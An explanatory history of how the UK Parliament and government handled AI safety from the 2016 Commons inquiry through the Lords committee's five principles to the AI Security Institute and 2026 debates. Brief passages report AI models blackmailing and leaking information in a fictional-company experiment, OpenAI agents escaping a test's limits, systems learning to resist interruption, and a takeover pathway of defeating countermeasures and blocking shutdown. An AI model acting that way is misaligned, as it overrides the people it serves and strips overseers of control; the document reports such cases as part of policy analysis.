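# AI safety in the UK Parliament and government, from the first committee reports to the AI Safety Institute

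## How Parliament and government take up a technological risk

AI safety, broadly the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, became a subject of British politics in the decade after 2016, when a House of Commons committee held an inquiry into robotics and AI. In November 2023 the government founded an institute to test the most capable models. By January 2026 members of the House of Lords were debating a moratorium on machines more capable than any person, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*.

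The British Parliament has two chambers, the Commons and the Lords. Voters elect the members of the Commons (MPs), while most members of the Lords (peers) are appointed. The prime minister and other ministers make up the government, and nearly all of them belong to one of the two chambers. Any member can warn about a technology, but acting on the warning usually requires ministers, because they control most of the time the Commons has for making law.

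### Select committees

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers that takes evidence and publishes recommendations. Ministers cannot be members. The government must respond to the recommendations but need not accept them. Inquiries follow no fixed template, but most run in much the same way, according to *Select committees*, an explainer by the Institute for Government, a think tank. The committee publishes terms of reference, which set the scope, and invites written evidence. Academics, companies, lobby groups and private individuals submit it, and the committee calls some of them to answer questions in person. Ministers often give evidence last. At a Business and Trade Committee hearing on 8 July 2026, for example, three ministers made up the final panel (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026, transcript, questions 195 to 237).

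The members then agree a report, which the chair tries to make unanimous because a united committee is harder to ignore. The government has promised to reply within two months but often takes longer.

Committee reports are not binding. The House gives committees the power to gather evidence and report but keeps the power to make law, and the government has promised to reply to their reports, not to agree with them. Committees can send for "persons, papers and records", but they cannot compel ministers to attend, and the Institute for Government notes a general acceptance that they cannot enforce a summons against anyone else. They rely on goodwill and the fear of embarrassment. That fear has some basis, since Amber Rudd resigned as Home Secretary in 2018 after inadvertently misleading a committee. A general election can also cut an inquiry short, because Commons committees cease to exist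 when Parliament dissolves, and their successors decide whether to continue the work.

The two Houses organise their committees differently. Each government department has a Commons committee of up to 11 members, which examines its spending, policies and administration for the whole of a parliament. It can return to the same minister again and again, and it need not hold an inquiry to do so. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) is simply a letter of 4 September 2026, in which the science committee asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, for an update after OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test. (ARIA is a public agency that funds research.)

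Lords committees do not shadow government departments, according to the UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. Some cover a broad field and continue from session to session, while special inquiry committees each examine one current issue and finish within a year. Peers propose subjects for these inquiries annually, and four are typically chosen, according to the UK Parliament's *What did Lords Select Committees do in 2024/25?*, so a proposal on a technological risk competes with proposals on other subjects. In 2020, the two subjects listed in Wired-Gov's *Two special inquiry committees recommended to the House* were risk planning and a national plan for sport. The Lords committee on AI in weapon systems was a special inquiry committee. It reported in December 2023, and the government replied two months later. Under the Lords rules that UK Parliament publishes, such a committee ceases to exist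 once it has completed its task, so others have to follow up if the government's reply is unsatisfactory.

### Debates and private members' bills

A debate puts ministers on the record without obliging them to act. Debates and committees can work together, as in a case described by the House of Lords Library, which briefs peers. On 3 December 2025 Liz Kendall, the science secretary, told the Commons science committee that she was considering laws for specific areas rather than one all-encompassing AI bill. A week later MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber of the Commons, and Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, said the committee would hold Kendall to her commitment to legislate.

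Peers have similar means. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a short debate on keeping advanced AI controllable. The minister who replied, Lord Leong, promised to write to peers whose questions he had no time to answer (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Members can also put questions in writing.

Backbenchers, the members who hold no government post, can try to make law through a private member's bill. In the Commons, a ballot at the start of each session selects 20 MPs, whose "ballot bills" get priority for debate. Other MPs can apply to argue for a bill in a ten-minute speech, or present one without debate. Peers hold their own ballot.

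Most private members' bills fail because they run out of time. The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) sets out the obstacles. The Commons reserves 13 Fridays a session for these bills, about 65 hours, and by custom speeches have no time limit, so one or two opponents can talk until debate stops at 2.30 pm. To end the debate sooner, supporters need the votes of 100 MPs on a day when most are away in their constituencies. Bills that the House has not reached by 2.30 pm go forward only if no one objects, and the government often does. If a bill would cost public money, only a minister can move the resolution that allows a committee to consider its clauses, so ministers can also stop a bill without a vote by not moving the resolution.

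The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* reports that of 2,516 such bills between 2010 and 2024, only 698 had a date for their first full debate and 110 became law, a little over 4 per cent. Just five of the 110 began in the Lords. A peer who introduces a bill on AI is therefore unlikely to see it become law, and its realistic use is to press ministers to legislate themselves. After one MP blocked a bill against "upskirting" in 2018, for example, the government brought in its own.

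### What ministers can do

Ministers have several policy tools that do not require a law. They use a strategy to state aims and direct money. *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024) begins its account of government policy with two strategies, the Industrial Strategy of 2017 and the National AI Strategy of 2021. A white paper contains firmer proposals and is often a step towards a bill, though the AI white paper of March 2023 set out only principles for existing regulators to apply to the uses of AI. A risk register is an official list of emergencies that could strike the country, with estimates of how likely and how damaging each would be. It guides planning but places no duty on companies.

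Ministers can create a public body without a statute. They presented the AI Safety Institute to Parliament in a command paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). More than a year later, they intended to give it a basis in law but had not yet done so.

The government writes the King's Speech, which the monarch reads out to open each session of Parliament. It lists the laws that ministers intend to propose, though they may not follow through. In the July 2024 speech, the new Labour government repeated, in similar terms, its election pledge of binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing of 12 October 2026, Rough (2026) found that no such legislation had followed.

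Only an Act passed by both Houses can impose new duties backed by penalties, and an Act may leave the actual rules for later. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had made none when Rough wrote.

### The terms of the argument

Near-term harm is damage that AI systems already do or could soon do, such as fraud, disinformation or lost jobs. Rough gives the example of a diagnostic tool that works less well for minority ethnic groups because of biased training data. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties or the collapse of essential services. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

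In October 2023 the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on evidence, counted "societal collapse" as well as extinction as an existential risk in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a UK government paper that is not official policy. The paper found too little evidence to rule out such a risk from AI, but reported that many experts thought it very unlikely. To pose such a risk, an AI system would have to gain control over something like weapons or financial systems, defeat the measures people took against it and keep them from switching it off. Much of the disagreement is about how likely those steps are. Some experts also objected that claims about hypothetical systems are hard to test, and that focusing on them may draw attention away from more certain harms.

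Two hypothetical kinds of system recur in these arguments. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and a superintelligence would far exceed people in nearly every intellectual task. POST, Parliament's office for science and technology, defines both in much this way but warns that its definitions are not universally agreed. In 2023 experts consulted by the Government Office for Science put the arrival of AGI anywhere between 2025 and 2070, or never. In December 2025 the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the government's testers at the AI Security Institute, called it plausible that current trends would lead to AGI in the coming years. Whether a model counts as AGI may matter less than it seems, since its danger depends on what it can do and how people use it.

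Alignment means making an AI system act as people intend and in keeping with human values. It is difficult because developers have to turn their wishes into objectives, and a system can pursue an objective in ways nobody wanted. The House of Lords Library cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI models harmless business goals inside a fictional company, and the models resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information.

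The UK government defines AI safety broadly. Shortly before the international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, officials defined it in *AI Safety Summit* (2023) as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", while acknowledging that there was no universally agreed definition. Their definition covered deliberate and accidental harm, whether physical, psychological or economic, and whether to one person or the whole world. But they focused the summit mainly on misuse, for instance in a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other processes. The definition therefore did little to show which harms the government would prioritise. Before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, had noted that "AI safety" was not an established term and urged the government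 to define it broadly.

Three years later Rough still found disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Technical researchers have typically tried to build systems that are reliable, secure and obedient to instructions, and to check this before release. Others argue that safety depends on the setting where people use a system, so a model that tests well might still do harm in a badly run hospital. Some work focuses on catastrophic risks from future systems. Experts disagree about whether superintelligence is possible and, if it is, whether anyone could control it.

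### Before 2016

The fear of losing control of machines is nearly as old as the computer. The House of Lords Library traces it to Alan Turing's "Intelligent machinery: a heretical theory", which first appeared in a journal in 1996, long after his death. Turing expected thinking machines to surpass people before long and, at some stage, to take control. In the 1960s I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken codes with him at Bletchley Park, added an argument about how fast this could happen. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* later quoted Good's remark that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

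The best-known official study of AI in the following decade was the mathematician James Lighthill's 1973 report to the Science Research Council, which funded academic research. Lighthill wrote that much of the field had fallen well short of its promises. He doubted that AI would achieve much, and his report was not about its dangers.

By 2012 ministers were hopeful again, and named robotics and autonomous systems one of "Eight Great Technologies" for the country. According to the Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page, a national strategy for innovation followed in 2014, and in March 2015 the government agreed to a leadership council to oversee it. MPs therefore began their inquiry when the government was already promoting the industry.

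### Main events, 2016 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Commons Science and Technology Committee examines robotics and AI | Science and Technology Committee |
| 2017 | Government publishes its Industrial Strategy | Seger |
| 2020 | Lords Liaison Committee recommends an inquiry into risk planning | Wired-Gov |
| 2021 | Government publishes the National AI Strategy | Seger |
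| March 2023 | Government publishes its AI white paper | Seger |
| August 2023 | Commons committee publishes interim report on AI governance | Seger |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit meets at Bletchley Park | House of Lords Library |
| 2 November 2023 | Prime minister launches the AI Safety Institute | House of Lords Library |
| 1 December 2023 | Lords committee reports on AI in weapon systems | House of Lords Library |
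| 21 May 2024 | UK joins the Seoul declaration on AI | House of Lords Library |
| June 2024 | Labour manifesto promises binding regulation | House of Lords Library |
| 17 July 2024 | King's Speech repeats the commitment | House of Lords Library |
| 10 January 2025 | Government replies to the Commons committee on AI governance | House of Lords Library |
| 13 January 2025 | Government responds to the AI Opportunities Action Plan | House of Lords Library |
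| 14 February 2025 | AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | House of Lords Library |
| 16 October 2025 | Head of MI5 raises AI systems that may evade human control | House of Lords Library |
| 10 December 2025 | MPs debate AI safety in Westminster Hall | House of Lords Library |
| 18 December 2025 | AI Security Institute publishes its Frontier AI Trends Report | House of Lords Library |
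| 8 January 2026 | Peers debate the control of advanced AI | Parallel Parliament |
| 29 January 2026 | Peers debate a moratorium on superintelligent AI | Westminster Brief |
| 2026 | Crime and Policing Act creates powers to regulate on AI safety | Rough |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents escape the limits of a test | House of Commons |
| 4 September 2026 | Commons science committee writes to the AI minister | House of Commons |
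| 12 October 2026 | Commons Library publishes its briefing on AI safety | Rough |

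## Ethics and accountability: the committee inquiries of 2016 to 2020

The Commons Science and Technology Committee opened its own inquiry into AI in March 2016, after it asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy and the government could not produce one, according to the committee's report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The committee invited evidence on jobs and skills, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. It received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited Google DeepMind, the London company whose AlphaGo program had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol.

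Most witnesses who spoke about safety meant it in a sense familiar to engineers and lawyers. To them, a safe machine worked as its makers intended and did not discriminate. Someone could explain its decisions, and a person or a company had to answer for any harm it did.

### Machines that work, and someone to answer for them

Nick Jennings, who represented the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, told MPs that with enough investment engineers could prove that a fixed program will do one thing and never do another. A learning system may keep changing after its release, so a proof about the original version may not hold a year later. Jennings said in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) of 24 May that science had no general method for checking such systems. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, knew of no clear path to one.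 Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, said this was partly because researchers had focused on slightly better scores on tasks such as classifying images, and had treated how their programs reached the answers as secondary.

The committee's example of a decision that nobody could explain came from AlphaGo. In one game the program played a move so unusual that commentators took it for a malfunction, and it won the game. People could describe how AlphaGo had learned to play but could not fully reconstruct why it chose that move. This hardly matters in a board game, but a patient whose treatment depends on a program may want a reason. The Labour MP Graham Stringer asked whether opaque systems could be of much practical use in surgery if patients could not properly consent to their decisions.

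Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that people might accept an opaque system if statistics showed it to be safer, but that this would have a drawback. He treated transparency as a matter of degree, depending on who can understand the system (its programmers, its users or the public) and in how much detail.

Bias can enter a system unintentionally. The committee cited press reports that Google's photo app had automatically labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. Such programs learn from sample images, and one trained mostly on white faces will recognise other faces less well. Dave Coplin of Microsoft told MPs that programmers also build their own biases into their code. The committee could not tell how much attention developers were paying to the problem.

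The question of who should be held responsible for a machine's actions came up mainly over driverless cars and weapons. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, described a car that causes one kind of harm in order to avoid another. It said liability might fall on the manufacturer, the software developers or the owner, and that if Parliament left this to the courts, the law would develop only after something had gone wrong. As a partial answer, the government proposed in July 2016 that compulsory insurance should cover motorists who had handed full control to the car, and that the courts should work out responsibility under the existing law on negligence and defective products.

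Unless someone can explain how an AI system reached a decision, it is hard to show that the decision was biased, to find the fault behind an accident or to decide who should pay. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory wanted investigators to be able to recover the logic of any decision that had disastrous results. He thought people trusted airlines partly because of the thorough investigations that follow a crash.

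### What the researchers on long-term risk asked for

The committee received a joint submission from four organisations that worked on more distant dangers: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. They wanted a "Warnock-Style" commission, modelled on the inquiry into the ethics of IVF that Baroness Warnock led in the early 1980s. The Oxford Martin School (2016), which housed the Future of Humanity Institute, reported that the institute had also proposed industrial and governmental regulatory bodies to keep AI development safe and responsible.

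Jennings, who had no part in the submission, also recommended the Warnock model. A permanent authority on fertility treatment had followed the Warnock inquiry, and he thought this had worked well. By contrast, nobody had engaged the public early enough about genetically modified plants.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt urged governments not to assume that AI's abilities had a clear upper limit, and to prefer broad principles that could be applied flexibly as the technology changed. He told MPs that in several surveys of AI researchers, the average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the 2020s. He admitted that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but he thought they knew the technology better than outsiders did.

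He asked legislators not to try to settle the long-term questions yet, but to make rules for the next few years that would still make sense if the machines became far more capable, because arrangements tend to stick once they are in place. He also wanted more safety research. For most technologies he would have thought it too early, since safety is easier to study when there is something built to examine, but he made an exception for AI because its effects could be so large.

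Chris Green, a Conservative MP, asked how anyone would align a machine's values with human morals. Cotton-Barratt said researchers were still planning how to approach that problem. Reasonable people disagreed about whether it would be easy or hard, he said, so there was no basis for assuming it would be easy. He suggested that machines might make minor decisions alone, but that a person should have a real say in any decision that was important enough.

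Another member, Labour's Jim Dowd, asked the other panel that day whether the public feared autonomous systems that people "may not be able to control". Philip Nelson, who chaired Research Councils UK, said such fears were understandable but that regulation and proper testing should allay them. He pointed to trials in which driverless cars had fewer accidents than ordinary ones. His answer dealt with reliability, and a low accident rate is good evidence that a car drives well. But it is little evidence of whether people could correct a much more capable system that had learned to pursue the wrong goal.

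Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher and co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made the most direct appeal in his written evidence of April 2016, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He reminded MPs that I. J. Good had tried to estimate the economic value of an ultra-intelligent machine. Good used the economist John Maynard Keynes as his unit. Someone had put Keynes's worth to the economy at £100 billion, and Good guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much. But he warned that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect might be hugely harmful instead.

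Price argued that the commercial incentives had become obvious since Good's day. Each step towards such a machine would be valuable in itself, so companies and governments would keep taking them by default. He recommended a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser to monitor the long-term future of AI. He wanted its remit to be explicitly long-term from the start, because he expected short-term concerns to displace distant ones.

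The committee used part of this evidence in its chapter on ethical and legal issues, which begins with safety and control. MPs cited Cotton-Barratt's remarks on AlphaGo and on transparency. They also mentioned a "kill switch" that DeepMind was working on with Oxford academics. If interruptions reduce the reward a system learns from, it may learn to prevent them. The researchers wanted people to be able to interrupt such a system repeatedly without teaching it to resist. MPs also noted that researchers from Google, OpenAI and two American universities had just published a paper on AI safety problems. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written the kill-switch paper, was a researcher, quoted both passages when it announced the committee's report.

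The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee mostly used what these witnesses said about machines that already existed. The chapter contains nothing on when human-level AI might arrive, on alignment, or on rules that could still work after a leap in capability. The introduction has one paragraph on general AI, in which the committee noted disagreement about whether it was even possible and cited Stephen Hawking's warning against dismissing it as science fiction. Even the kill switch, which concerns a machine that might resist correction, appears under software testing.

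Tania Mathias, the committee's interim chair, made the same point in public. She said AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots of Star Wars, according to *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), Wired-Gov's copy of the committee's press notice.

### The proposed Commission and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Witnesses broadly agreed that AI needed some form of governance but differed over how soon it should include regulation. techUK, which represents technology companies, called ethical and legal frameworks "vital" but warned that too much regulation at this stage could stifle innovation. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, wanted tests in Britain first and rules once people understood the problems better. But Mike Wilson of ABB Robotics, which makes industrial robots, complained that standards and law were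 already falling behind the technology. Innovate UK had heard researchers and companies ask for a framework they could plan around. Companies, engineers' associations and the European Parliament were drafting their own principles, but the head of Nesta, an innovation foundation, had pointed out that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

MPs decided it was too soon to regulate the whole field. They recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The Commission would establish principles for developing and using AI, and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit AI's progress. Its members would include lawyers, social scientists and philosophers as well as computer scientists and engineers, along with people from industry, campaign groups and the public. It would work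 closely with a Council of Data Ethics, which the government had already agreed to set up at the same institute after an earlier report from the committee.

The proposal met the joint submission's request for a commission and half of Price's request. The body would be permanent, and its remit covered "potential developments" as well as recent ones, but did not protect long-term questions from being crowded out. Cotton-Barratt had been less insistent on a new body when he appeared before MPs. Asked whether AI needed an ethics council separate from the one for data science, he said the data council was probably enough for the moment, and that the question might need revisiting in a few years.

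The Alan Turing Institute wrote a letter about the proposed Commission on 21 October 2016, and the Science and Technology Committee published the government's reply to its report on 16 January 2017, according to the committee's list of publications. Three days later, the two chairs of a Royal Society and British Academy project on data governance welcomed the government's "signal" that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and the soundest regulation for AI (British Academy, 2017). Their welcome does not mention a Commission, and signalling that it would consult experts committed the government to much less than creating a permanent body with its own remit would have.

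The government never set up the Commission, but it did create a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. By November 2018 the Centre had a new chair and the government was consulting on its role and objectives, as Lord Clement-Jones told peers in a debate (Hansard, 2018). The consultation covered access to public datasets and the governance of "data trusts", arrangements for sharing data under agreed rules. The Centre was starting one study on bias and another on microtargeting, the use of personal data to aim messages at small groups.

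The Centre's initial programme was thus closer to that of the Council of Data Ethics than to that of the Commission. The committee had therefore made some progress on bias and the use of personal data, which had been among the main concerns of the 2016 inquiry. Nobody was yet responsible for monitoring how far the technology might develop.

### The Lords committee and its five principles

On 29 June 2017 the House of Lords appointed 13 peers to a temporary Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. Over nine months the committee considered about 225 written submissions, held 22 sessions of oral evidence and attended a training session on neural networks. Its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), published on 16 April, contains 74 recommendations.

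The peers shared most of the Commons committee's concerns and were firmer about some of them. They warned that regulators might have to ban opaque AI systems in sensitive areas of life unless companies made them easier to understand. They asked the government to encourage a more diverse AI workforce and new ways of auditing datasets for prejudice. Witnesses disagreed about whether existing law was adequate when an AI system caused harm, so the peers asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to clarify it. They also worried that large companies with vast quantities of data might come to dominate the field, and called on the government and the competition authority to investigate.

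The peers also considered deliberate misuse. Here the researchers on existential risk did have some influence, because the committee cited a report on the malicious use of AI to which both the Oxford and Cambridge centres had contributed. The report warned that criminals could automate fraudulent emails tailored to each victim. The peers asked funders of AI research to make applicants show that they had considered how others might misuse their work.

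Like the MPs before them, the peers decided against a law specific to AI for the time being. They thought existing regulators were best placed to deal with it in their own sectors, provided that they had enough money and powers. In the meantime the committee offered five principles as the basis of a shared ethical code:

1. People should develop AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
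2. AI should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use AI to diminish the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities.
4. All citizens should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI.
5. AI should never hold "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive" human beings.

The code would be voluntary, though the committee thought it could later become the basis for regulation if necessary. The peers also wanted the government to convene a global summit on norms for the design, development and use of AI. Ministers held one at Bletchley Park five years later.

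### Why the peers set superintelligence aside

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had discussed superintelligence, and concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Its summary and Clement-Jones's speech in the later debate contain the main steps of the argument, which can be put like this:

1. Many of the hopes and fears that people attach to AI are out of line with reality.
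2. AI is already in wide use, and can do harm now through prejudice, opaque decisions, loss of privacy and lost jobs.
3. People can avoid those risks or reduce them.
4. Therefore the real risks of AI are the mundane ones, and policy should concentrate on them.

The peers had good grounds for thinking that the press exaggerated. Clement-Jones described coverage split between "lurid forecasts of doom" and blind optimism, and the systems of the day were narrow. AlphaGo, for example, could play only Go. Jennings had told MPs in 2016 that general AI of the kind seen in films was "an extremely long way away". But exaggeration in the press did not show that researchers were exaggerating too. In the surveys that Cotton-Barratt described, the average answer from people who worked on AI put human-level machines within the lifetime of many people then alive.

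Few of those who gave evidence would have disputed the second step. The third is an optimistic judgement about the risks of widespread use. The committee's own recommendations give it some support, since a government can arrange an audit of a dataset or clarify the law on liability. No one had a comparable remedy for a superintelligence. That may explain why the committee preferred to focus on other matters, but the lack of a remedy has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

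The conclusion follows from these three steps only with a further premise, either that superintelligence will never arrive or that it is distant enough for preparation to wait. The committee called present harms the real risks, but a danger 30 years away can also be real. Its argument would have been much stronger if it had said only that present harms were more urgent.

Price had already argued in his evidence to MPs that nobody should leave the subject to a later generation because it was difficult or sounded fanciful, or because neighbouring problems "simply seem more pressing". Two years later, the peers used the same word, "pressing", to describe the risks they preferred to deal with.

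The Lords committee had itself received contrary evidence. Simon Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk sent it a submission, prepared with help from several colleagues, that began with the benefits AI could bring. The Future of Humanity Institute's written evidence was explicit about long-term safety, according to *Artificial Intelligence?*, The Entrepreneurs Network's critical response to the committee's report. *Artificial Intelligence?* argued that the peers had neglected the subject and urged them to accept the institute's offer of help with policy. It conceded that Nick Bostrom, who led the institute and believed that AI threatened humanity's existence, had not gone into the risks when he appeared before the committee.

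The Entrepreneurs Network also drew on a survey in which most experts expected human-level AI to turn out well. It calculated from the results that 14 per cent thought superintelligent, hostile AI might arrive soon. The figure is a weak basis for a forecast because it combines several guesses about a technology that did not exist, but it is enough to show that the fear was not confined to journalists and film-makers. A committee examining a technology's risks would normally be interested in a fear held by that large a minority of the people who know the technology best.

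Neither Cotton-Barratt nor Price had asked for a law on superintelligence, and Cotton-Barratt had advised legislators against definitive answers. The peers could fairly have said that no one had told them what law to make. But the two had asked for research, rules designed to last and a small permanent body to keep watch, and these modest requests would have fitted easily among the committee's 74 recommendations. On the evidence available in 2018, the committee was right to put present harms first, but it had much less reason to treat distant harms as unreal.

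### Testing the rule on a weapon and a chatbot

The rule against an "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive" is the strictest of the five principles. How much it forbids depends on what "autonomous" means, though on a first reading it covers dangerous machines of any kind, present or future.

In May 2016 Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against weapons that cause unnecessary or unacceptable harm, described to MPs several degrees of human control over autonomous weapons. In one example, a commander picks out a particular object and the weapon strikes it. In another, the commander names a type of object and an area, and the weapon finds the targets itself. In a third, the commander sends out a weapon with a broad list of target types, over a wide area and for a long time, and could hardly predict where it would strike.

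Under the Lords' rule, a commander who picks out the object to attack has kept the power to hurt. If a weapon roams for a long time with a broad list of targets, that power seems to have passed to the weapon. The rule gives little guidance on cases between these two. Moyes was willing to let a commander choose a group of objects as the target, so long as the idea of a target kept some boundaries, but the rule does not define those boundaries.

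The Ministry of Defence could avoid the rule by defining autonomous weapons narrowly. Clement-Jones complained in Hansard that the ministry's reply to the Lords committee relied on a distinction between automated and autonomous weapons that no other country shared. Innovate UK had drawn a similar distinction for systems in general, telling MPs that an automated system usually carries out well-defined tasks with known outcomes, while an autonomous one can adapt to situations that its designers did not foresee. A ministry might therefore call a weapon automated if it compares passing vehicles with a fixed list and fires when it finds a match. The rule would then not apply, even though no person had chosen whom to kill.

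The government had said since 2015 that the existing laws of war were an adequate basis for judging any weapon, and that British weapons would always be under human control. Moyes wanted that control to be "meaningful", so that governments would have to spell out what it involved. He told MPs he thought the existing law would not be enough, because it requires commanders to judge whether each attack is proportionate, and no commander can know what he is judging if a single "attack" can cover several towns and go on for days. Article 36's *Ensuring meaningful human control* argued that defence interests were driving a policy that ought to reflect a wider view of AI in society.

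Moyes accepted that sensors and computers could make weapons more accurate and spare people nearby, and he saw little wrong with a weapon that disarmed itself on detecting a red cross on a vehicle. The rule allows that, since a power to hold fire is not a power to hurt. The rule is harder to apply to driverless cars. Any car can hurt people, so if "power" means ability, the rule would keep all driverless cars off the road. If it means authority to decide, the rule permits them until one has to choose between two harms, as in the Law Society's example.

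Deception is harder still, as an example in the committee's own report shows. The report opens with an imagined day in the near future, in which a customer phones her bank and "Sarah" arranges a new card for her. The customer soon realises that Sarah is a piece of software, and is a little unnerved not to have noticed sooner, but does not particularly mind. The software misled her for a moment, but the bank chose the name and the human voice, so the power to deceive belongs to the bank and a ban on autonomous deception does not cover it. The committee's remedy for hidden AI was a voluntary scheme under which companies would tell consumers when AI was making significant or sensitive decisions, which might not include replacing a bank card.

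Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that her savings are insured. If deception requires an intention to mislead, the chatbot has made a mistake and the rule does not apply, even if she loses money. If causing a false belief is enough, the rule forbids every chatbot that ever gets anything wrong. The wording seems best suited to a system that misleads people because doing so serves the goal its developers set, though nobody told it to mislead. To prove this, an investigator would need to know why the system answered as it did, so the ban on deception is hard to enforce unless developers also meet the committee's demand for intelligible AI.

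The Lords' principle is still clear enough to serve as a warning. Cotton-Barratt had given MPs a warning of the same kind, suggesting that machines deciding to take lives might be a "natural bright line", at which it would be wise to stop and think before crossing, though he said he was not sure. But a regulator who tried to apply the principle would have to decide what counts as autonomy and what counts as deceit, because it defines neither.

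### The debate of November 2018 and the follow-up

Peers debated the report on 19 November 2018, seven months after its publication. Clement-Jones said the committee was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk", who had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", but was not blindly optimistic either. He credited ministers with accepting that public trust required an ethical approach and committing to a national retraining scheme for workers, and the competition authority with recognising the problem of data monopolies. But he criticised the health department for giving only qualified support to transparency, and found the Ministry of Defence's definition of autonomous weapons "deeply worrying", especially as Britain appeared to be developing autonomous armed drones.

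DeepMind's health work showed that a company's assurance and a review panel it could close were poor substitutes for an outside body with its own powers. In 2016 MPs noted press reports about the company's access to NHS patient data and doubts over patients' consent. According to the Labour peer Lord Hollick, the deal with one London hospital covered 1.6 million patient records, and the Information Commissioner ruled that it had broken data protection law. When the Lords committee visited DeepMind, its members heard that Google, DeepMind's owner, had undertaken to leave the healthcare business with DeepMind in London. Google absorbed that business the week before the Lords debate, and DeepMind was also closing the independent panel that reviewed its health work. Hollick asked what the government would do about the apparent breach of the undertaking.

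Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the committee, was more concerned with public consent. He feared that the public would reject AI, as it had rejected genetically modified crops, if people felt that a few companies and officials had decided its benefits for them. He praised Warnock's work on reproductive technology as the better example. Jennings had made the same comparison to MPs two and a half years earlier.

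Clement-Jones wanted to know whether the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would have the resources it needed, and whether it would produce a national ethical framework. His committee no longer existed, so it could not pursue these questions itself. The Lords Liaison Committee, which recommends subjects for inquiries like his committee's, followed up its report in December 2020 with *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*. That year it also recommended the inquiry into risk planning, in which peers later considered AI as an extreme risk.

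## Extreme risk: AI in national risk planning

Emergency planners prepare for floods, blackouts and pandemics that may not come for decades, because the damage would be so great. Emergency planning was therefore a promising way for researchers worried about advanced AI to raise their concerns in government. They only had to persuade ministers that a catastrophe was possible and that the official method of ranking risks would misjudge it or leave it out, not that superintelligence was on its way.

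### The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is a group of MPs and peers who meet to discuss a particular subject. Parliament recognises these groups but gives them no powers or money, so charities or companies pay for many of the more active ones. A group can hold events, run inquiries and brief its members for debates. Unlike a select committee, it has no right to a reply from the government.

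The APPG for Future Generations grew out of a student research project. Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, of the Cambridge Future of Sentience Society, studied how different countries represent people who are not yet born. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which supported them, they chose an APPG for Britain because it would have direct access to politicians and remain independent of the government. CSER reported that the students created the group in October 2017 and launched it in Parliament on 22 January 2018, with the MP Daniel Zeichner as chair and 17 other MPs and peers as members. The members included Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of CSER.

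*New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations* (Hanton, 2018) reports that at the launch Rees named biology, cyber technology and AI as the sources of technological risk. The students said they wanted the group to focus on "extreme technological risks" (CSER).

In practice the group's work was broader. Students and volunteers ran it until March 2019, when paid staff took over. Two of those staff, Brian and Hilton, put its costs for the 13 months to June 2021 at £63,500 in their *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (2021), enough for about 1.7 full-time staff. Part of the money came from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. About a quarter of staff time went on the campaign for Lord Bird's private member's bill, which would have made the government assess how its policies affected future generations.

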